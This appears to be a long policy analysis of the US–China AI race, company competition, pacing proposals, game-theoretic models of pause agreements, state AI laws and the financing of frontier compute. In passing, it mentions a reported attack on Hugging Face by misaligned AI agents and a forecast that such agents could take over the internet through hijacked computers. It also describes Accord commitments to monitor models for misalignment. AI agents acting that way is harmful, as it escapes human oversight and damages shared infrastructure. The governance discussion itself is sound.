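The effect on Washington is harder to judge. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign and did so on the day R1 came out, so R1 gave the administration a new argument for a decision it had already made.

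The effect on Beijing was clearer. China's premier, Li Qiang, told officials that the country finally had a model it could be proud of, and government support for AI grew. In February 2025 Xi told a meeting of executives to concentrate on AI. A private company's success, achieved with little help from the state, had therefore strengthened the state's ambitions.

### Which race came first?

Transformer's history presents the technology industry as the main promoter of the idea that the United States is racing China to AGI. It points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Beijing also hasn't concentrated computing power in the way a national AGI project would need. It plans to connect hundreds of data centres into a shared pool by 2028, but the pool could serve ordinary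 businesses as well as one huge project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The worry is reasonable because companies know more about AI than most officials do, although companies that stand to gain can still be right about a threat.

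There is also a good case that security fears came first and were sincere. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy to offset Chinese and Russian military advances, and soon made AI and autonomous systems central to it. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. Three months later, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google employees objected to the company's work on Maven, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. At that time, the armed forces were trying to interest a reluctant company in military AI.

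The chip controls of October 2022 also came a month before ChatGPT made AI a huge consumer business. Transformer traces them to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched threats to human survival. The controls cost Nvidia sales, so they didn't benefit the whole industry. Biden's advisers later told Axios privately that keeping China from winning was their main concern about AI. If the threat had been only a public excuse, they would probably have said less about it in private.

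Some companies have also accepted losses. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The decision may also have hindered competitors, but its cost suggests that the company's stated concern about China is more than rhetoric.

Sincere officials could still have got some of their ideas from industry. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission that in 2021 called for tighter controls and five times as much military spending on AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million, funded two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration. (Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder.) Most likely, governments were already worried about military AI, and people in and around the industry persuaded them to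 worry about AGI as well.

#### Is it a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson think it is wrong to call the AI competition between the US and China a race, because a race has a finish line and countries can go on developing military AI indefinitely. A lead also tends not to last, because competitors copy the leader's methods, hire its researchers or train their models on its output. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If AI knowledge spreads this easily, American developers that work faster also help their Chinese competitors advance faster.

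Some technologies are harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines for decades, because these depend on factories and skills that take years to build. The best AI models also depend on enormous quantities of advanced chips. A six-month lead could also matter a great deal if a war began during that time.

They also call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true. Each government treats the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response. There is at least anecdotal evidence of this. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China.

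Arbel and Tokson argue that without the idea of a race, companies would still compete but would balance safety and speed more carefully. This seems optimistic, since OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time in 2025 to keep up with American rivals. Arbel and Tokson themselves suggest that the race with China may be only an "alibi" for developers that neglect safety, in which case ending the race would not necessarily end the neglect.

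#### The five families

Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, expects peace to have a larger effect on companies. He compares the leading American developers to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, and argues that less competition between the superpowers would reduce the companies' need for "mafia-like behavior". He gives little detail on how this would happen. Companies might feel less pressure to help their country win, or they might lose an excuse for secrecy and speed.

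Ferguson's own comparison with the Cold War and the Mafia wars suggests that peace between the United States and China might not end the race between AI companies. The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by his account the Mafia wars continued until prosecutors broke up the leadership in the mid-1980s. He also proposes a separate agreement between the companies to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public, which they would have little need for if peace between states were enough.

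### Which links would break?

Companies could stop competing if they merged or if a common rule held them all back.

| Link | Strength of the evidence | If states made peace | If companies stopped competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies invoke China to win favours | Strong that they do, weak that it makes policy more hostile | Mostly ends, though companies could cite jobs or growth instead | Continues, since even a monopoly wants contracts and light rules |
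| A company's release alarms a foreign government | Strong for Beijing, mixed for Washington | Mostly ends, apart from economic worries | Weakens, with fewer surprising releases |
| Governments reward speed with contracts and protection | Moderate | Weakens | Continues |
| Export controls push China towards its own chips | Strong | Weakens, but China keeps its new factories | Continues |
| Beijing presses executives to catch up | Moderate | Weakens, but China still wants economic growth | Continues |
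| Companies respond directly to foreign competitors | Strong | Continues | Ends |

Ending the US–China rivalry would weaken more of these links than ending company competition would, but the links are not equally important. Companies would still react to foreign competitors, and they can do so faster than governments can. They responded to R1 within days, while Beijing took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to start pressing Chinese executives.

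Some effects of the rivalry could also outlast it. By 11 May 2026 the American government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Even if the rivalry ended, a Chinese company might well keep buying from Huawei in case the next American president changed the rules again.

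## Whether domestic regulation could restrain companies if rivalry subsided

Peace between the United States and China could make it easier to regulate American AI companies, but fear of China can't be the only obstacle. Several American states have passed AI safety laws despite the rivalry, and the European Union has delayed some of its rules without being in an arms race with anyone. Still, if American politicians hesitate to restrict AI companies because they fear falling behind China, peace would remove that fear, and Congress could then pass a common rule that slows every company at once. The possible benefit is large, since in Gan's model of three companies a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

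### Amodei's proposal and the replies to it

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

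Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

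The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had already signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop tools for pacing, as the AI Futures Project notes. President Trump refused. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari (2026), *AI slow down*) and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation had some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible.

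Qian's contacts in Washington could not say how long a lead over China they wanted, and she doubts that any lead would be long enough for them. She thinks their fear has little to do with the measured gap between American and Chinese models. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to China's other supposed advantages, such as its researchers, electricity and data. Qian finds most of these unconvincing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI.

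One popular way to lengthen the lead is to speed up American AI, including AI that improves itself. Doing so would add to the danger Amodei wants to reduce, and if Qian is right, the longer lead wouldn't make anyone in Washington feel ready to slow down.

### How much of the lead regulation would cost

Several writers argue that the United States could regulate its companies now without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The developers train on the output of American models, copy methods that already work and buy specialised training data after it has become cheap. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Copying from American models seems to cut that lead by about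 half.

If American companies held back each new model for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. But the delay would protect only against the risks of public release, because the companies could keep using the models internally and building better ones.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and concludes that it has room to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the safety rules people were proposing, such as mandatory testing, at perhaps 1–2%. That figure does not cover a long pause. These rough estimates suggest that fear of China is a poor reason to reject modest regulation, though it could be a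 good reason to reject a rule that nearly stopped research.

### Laws passed despite the rivalry

American states have moved to regulate AI companies while international rivalry continues. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315. All three are mainly about transparency.

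| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar, with most incidents reported within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Yes, within the EU |
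| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Check AI used for purposes such as hiring and lending | Yes, once the duties apply |

Stronger American bills have been vetoed or weakened. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul required before signing removed it. Fear of China does not seem to have decided either case. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models and ignored how people would use them, and technology companies had lobbied hard against both bans.

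The argument that regulation would help China has more influence in Washington, though it doesn't always succeed there. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws said in 2025 that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The White House tried again with a framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

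The European delay has little to do with military rivalry. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards were not ready, and businesses complained about the cost. European leaders also worried about falling behind the United States and China economically, and they would have the same worry without military rivalry.

The delay does not affect the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, which are stricter than any American law. Strict rules are probably easier to pass where there are few frontier developers than in California, which has most of the leading American ones.

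### Halting with a follower close behind

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to the takeoff model to work out what happens when one country regulates and the other keeps racing. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. In Gan's main scenario δ is 10.6%, so this learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, and must close the rest mostly through its own research.

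The effect is easiest to see if the follower's own research goes at a constant speed. Let u be the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress when the leader halts. A follower that had been keeping pace then takes

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

times its original lag to catch up. If u is 3.9, the answer is about 2, and a six-month lag becomes a 12-month catch-up. Gan did not discover the 12 months, however. Both it and the six months come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out how much the follower must be borrowing for both to be true. If the follower borrowed only 41% of its progress, it would catch up in 7.6 months.

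A halted leader can therefore wait longer than its lead suggests, but not for very long. Two milder limits reduce the danger from the leader's own systems but, when a follower is racing, raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world. A monthly risk ceiling, under which the government slows development whenever the danger would exceed a limit, lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. Making companies use older models for their research lowers it to 68%.

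| Policy in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The first two limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable. This lets the follower catch up, so the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer. A steady limit on computing power or an early pause puts more of the delay earlier, which leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous stage.

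This result depends on the middle column's assumption that the first country to build the most advanced AI can somehow make the other country's systems safe. In the last column, the follower continues regardless, so the ceiling does no extra harm and the rule about older models helps slightly. The lowest risk the leader achieves alone in Gan's comparison is 67%, which requires cutting capability research to 0.85% of its computing power, barely enough to stay ahead, and using 25% for safety.

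### What peace changes in the model

If rivalry subsided, the leading country might only become less afraid of being overtaken, which could be dangerous if the other country's companies kept racing for profit. If the leader followed the common rule from Gan's three-company model, which leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, a racing rival would overtake it in about 13.6 months. Raising the share to 0.85% would be just enough to keep the leader ahead, but without extra safety research the global risk would still be 72%, most of it from the rival.

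The risk falls most when both countries slow down. If both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, it falls to 27%, and with a 24-month pause it falls to 7%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both eventually finish, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, largely because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast.

Each country also has to trust the other not to cheat. In Gan's game-theoretic model, each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and they share control equally unless one cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After subtracting costs, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it alone advances, so each is tempted to cheat.

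Gan does not model peace, but peace should make strategic control less valuable. The table shows what happens if only this value changes in Gan's example.

| Value of control | Both pause | Cheat alone | Both race | Wait while the other races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Monitoring can hold an agreement together for about 19 months |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Monitoring can do so for about 30 months |
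| 2.3 | 1.74 | 1.84 | 0.49 | 0.60 | Cheating pays, and the other country would not respond |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Neither country wants to cheat |

A modest improvement in relations makes an agreement last longer, and a large one removes the temptation to cheat. With an improvement between the two, each country still wants to cheat but would rather tolerate the other's cheating than start a race. Detecting cheating then doesn't help, because neither country would respond to it. The numbers are illustrative, so they can't establish where the United States and China would fall.

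The agreements in the first two rows eventually fail because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years. The other country must therefore detect cheating faster and faster, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the first row, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree.

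Gan also points out that a follower that cheated in the main scenario would overtake the paused leader but still not finish first. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. This is a good reason to think peace would help, although a temporary lead would also be very valuable to a company.

### Checking a rival's data centres

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Governments would have to move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let other countries check the results. Armed forces might refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Friendlier relations should make them more willing, but inspectors would still need the technology and the right to enter.

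Rivalry could also subside too late for domestic regulation to work. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, which inspectors would find much harder to detect. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, other countries may never be sure that every copy is gone, because each one fits on an ordinary hard drive.

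The United States and China have made only a small start. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. They did not announce limits on AI or inspections of data centres, and by early December the talks seemed to have produced little else in public. Still, this is progress from their previous official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, which led to no agreement. Further progress may be slow even if both sides are sincere. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972.

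### Would the fear end with the military threat?

The United States has feared losing a technology race to a military ally before. In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips. The Reagan administration opposed Fujitsu's attempt to buy the chipmaker Fairchild, and Fujitsu gave up in 1987. That year, 14 American companies founded Sematech, a research group that received about $100 million a year from the Pentagon. Officials worried about American jobs and about relying on foreign chips for weapons, even though Japan was no military threat.

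An American president at peace with China could still worry about losing to it in AI, because "whoever wins AI wins" makes sense for the economy as well as for war. But the fear would probably be milder, and it would be harder to argue that a few months of safety testing threatened the country's survival.

### Money, antitrust and relocation

Companies would keep lobbying even if fear of China subsided. American companies and other groups spent $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main market regulators, according to Il Foglio. Most of this spending was unrelated to AI. But Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets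 was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

Some critics worry more about the rules that companies want. Il Foglio suspects that Amodei's proposal would raise his competitors' costs, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's proposed federal rules partly address the concern about small companies. According to The Decoder, they would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The rules would also let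 a government agency block a dangerous model.

If Congress did nothing, companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this might rule out a coordinated pause. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful.

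Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption would be risky because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. The Defense Production Act already lets the government protect some agreements between competitors from antitrust claims if they help national defence, but that justification would be harder to use if interstate rivalry subsided. Congress could still impose the same delay on every company, which is a good reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

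A law might also encourage companies to move. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A federal law would remove the advantage of moving to Texas but not of moving abroad. However, frontier developers can't easily take their data centres abroad, and American export controls limit where the best chips can go. If rivalry subsided, Washington might have less reason to control chip sales, which could make moving easier. Barnett warns that if chips spread too widely, governments may be unable to find enough of them to enforce a limit.

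Weak enforcement is already a problem. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework did not require them in that case. A company that writes its own safety plan can leave room for such disagreements. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce because officials could measure how much a company used, though they would first need access to the data centres.

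### The White House Accord

Two weeks after rejecting Amodei's call to slow down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

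The Accord shows that the government can get most leading American developers to accept the same safety measures while the rivalry continues. It was probably easy to sign because it limits neither speed nor computing power. It also leaves the companies a lot of freedom over their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or method of testing. In November, Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* that it did not say who was qualified to do an audit or what made an auditor independent. One company could hire a strict evaluator and another could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's company sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she is right that the Accord leaves these terms undefined.

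Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is a serious investment in oversight, but an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company may hesitate to criticise it. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for the evaluations.

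The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, but they do not seem to have published any by early December. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. If it recommended making the audits compulsory and letting auditors block unsafe models, the United States could have a rule that applied to all the companies long before its rivalry with China subsided.

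## Whether rising costs will turn company races into state-backed races

Frontier developers spend more on computing every year. If private investors stopped paying for it, the companies might ask governments for help, and governments that fund a company usually want a say in what it does. The companies could then end up competing on behalf of their countries rather than for customers.

### One training run and a whole computing estate

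A decade ago, the most expensive training run in the world cost less than $1 million. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to put the record in July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, which means the record has roughly doubled each year since 2023. Other estimates of growth are higher. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with chips and staff as the largest expenses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times a year, because developers use five times as much computing power each year while a dollar buys only 49% more of it.

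A training run that costs $500 million today would cost $4 billion in three years if costs doubled annually, but $21 billion if they grew 3.5 times a year. The slower rate may be too low, because developers now reveal little about their largest runs and Epoch AI could therefore have missed some.

These estimates include chip costs only for the part of the chips' working life that a training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it lasts five years, a three-month run accounts for about $2.1 billion of these costs. A developer can rent the data centre for those three months, but someone must first pay the $38 billion to build it.

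| | Newest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 2 to 3.5 times a year |
| Anthropic's computing, for all purposes | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4 times a year |
| OpenAI's computing, for all purposes | About $50 billion in 2026 | 3 times a year |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | Third quarter up 84% on a year earlier |

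The last row comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It overlaps with the other rows because Google and Amazon rent computing power to Anthropic. It also overstates the cost of the frontier race, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power goes to other users.

Companies can pay for a single training run without government help. A $500 million run would cost less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Companies are much more likely to need that help with data centres.

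### Who has paid so far

Private investors have already outspent the state-run Manhattan Project as a share of American GDP. The project took 0.4%, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The four companies plan to spend more than 2% in 2026, although some of this will go abroad or to things other than AI.

Customers pay for a growing share of the rising costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. In the second quarter, its revenue was nearly 15 times higher than a year earlier, while those costs were four times higher. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

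Anthropic could also borrow before it had much revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

Epoch AI published this in August, before investors became more nervous. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four largest companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses will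 bring in (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). Anthropic's share sale in November still succeeded, so investors were still willing to fund a company they liked.

Anthropic has less margin for error than its recent growth suggests. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it by 4.4 over a year. Its spending on computing is growing almost as fast. If revenue growth fell to 20% a quarter and computing spending still quadrupled each year, that spending would exceed revenue in about nine months.

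Better methods and cheaper chips should cut the cost of matching a $500 million model to roughly $110 million after a year, even at Barnett's lowest estimate of how fast methods improve. Trailing companies therefore seldom need government backing to catch up with last year's frontier. Staying at the frontier still gets more expensive, because companies spend the savings on larger models and usage grows faster than computing costs fall, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes.

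### From a guarantee to a stake

Companies can borrow more cheaply if somebody richer promises to repay the lenders. In the largest of Anthropic's deals, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of that money. The largest protected loan, for $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected loan pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference. Still, the promise could save up to $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion loan.

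Google similarly guarantees rent on the data centres that Anthropic will use, but Google is now spending more than it earns too. If sales fell short of expectations and suppliers could no longer afford such guarantees, a company might ask the government for one. It might first ask for things that cost taxpayers little, such as federal land, a faster connection to the electricity grid or a long contract. The government could ask for shares or a veto in return. Officials would then have a reason to protect the company from its competitors, because they would share the blame if it failed.

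Governments already have several kinds of arrangement with AI companies and their suppliers.

| State's role | Example | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each | Use of the models, on agreed terms |
| Research partner | The Genesis Mission, an American programme for using AI in science | $2.4 billion of computing from developers, according to Townhall |
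| Landlord | Energy Department sites offered for private data centres | Rent and lease conditions |
| Guarantor | The support for OpenAI that people argued about in 2025 | Nothing, since the government gave no guarantee |
| Ordinary shareholder | 9.9% of Intel, Gulf funds' shares in OpenAI and xAI | Possible profits, and perhaps influence |
| Shareholder with special rights | 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary | A board seat |
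| Owner | No leading American or Chinese developer so far | Full control |

Companies sometimes help the state too. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) says developers have promised computing power to the government as part of the Genesis Mission. This costs them money but may win them goodwill.

The argument about guarantees began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She withdrew the word within hours. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of America's five or more major developers failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In late October, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend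 a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

Sacks's reasoning is sound as long as there are five developers. If rising costs left only two, a government that feared China would find it much harder to let one of them fail.

The US government has since become much more interested in owning company shares. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals worth around $30 billion in Trump's second term. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, July 2026) described talks about a government share in OpenAI. When Time magazine asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a government stake by July.

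A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's latest valuation, seven times what the government paid for its Intel shares. If delaying an unsafe model cut OpenAI's value by 4%, the government would lose $2.5 billion on paper. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of this kind of conflict of interest, comparing the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

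#### China and the Gulf

Chinese developers may need state support sooner than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in 2025. The AI fund is smaller than Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, so it could not support a frontier developer for long. Chips are a larger problem for China than money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, and more money would not quickly close that gap.

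The size of a state's stake in a company is a poor measure of its influence. The United States owns nearly 10% of Intel but has no seat on its board, while Chinese state bodies got a board seat at ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 with a 1% stake.

Companies can also take money from foreign governments. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX took part in OpenAI's latest fundraising, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February. Singapore's sovereign fund helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic the same month (GIC, 2026). In a 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, Amodei wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money. These investments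 make the companies less dependent on Washington, but they don't bring them into a Gulf military race, because the investors have only minority stakes and the American government controls exports of AI chips.

### What state backing would do to safety

A developer with government backing would need less revenue from its next launch, so it could more easily delay that launch for another three months of testing. But it might also become careless. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how companies that expect the state to rescue them stop watching their costs. Lenders whose loans are guaranteed by the government have less reason to ask whether an accident could bankrupt the company. The company can also keep racing after private investors would have stopped it. A government could make its funding conditional on safety measures, but if it were paying to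 beat a rival, it might prefer to set deadlines.

State backing would probably also bring more secrecy, which would mean fewer outside testers. Its effect on the number of competitors is harder to predict. In the Armstrong model, when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of developers. State backing therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces the number of developers by a larger factor than it raises their average enmity.

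The next table is based on the earlier example of two hostile countries with three developers each, and on the assumption that state backing raises enmity towards foreign developers from 0.9 to the maximum of 1.

| | Developers | Average enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 6 | 0.70 | 76% |
| Costs force one company in each country to quit | 4 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Governments keep all six going | 6 | 0.76 | 78% |
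| One state-backed project in each country | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |

The third row is the worst because a government that guarantees every company's debts adds enmity and keeps competitors in the race that would otherwise have dropped out. Merging the developers into national projects still reduces the risk, as it did in the earlier example, because average enmity cannot triple from 0.7.

This can change if everyone knows how far ahead everyone else is. In the earlier example, an American rival one month behind limited the leader to 21% of complete safety. A merger would remove that rival, leaving a Chinese project six months behind, and with an enmity of 1 the limit would rise to 50%. But if China also merged its developers and this cut the gap to less than two and a half months, the American project would be less safe than the company it replaced.

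### One national project or two

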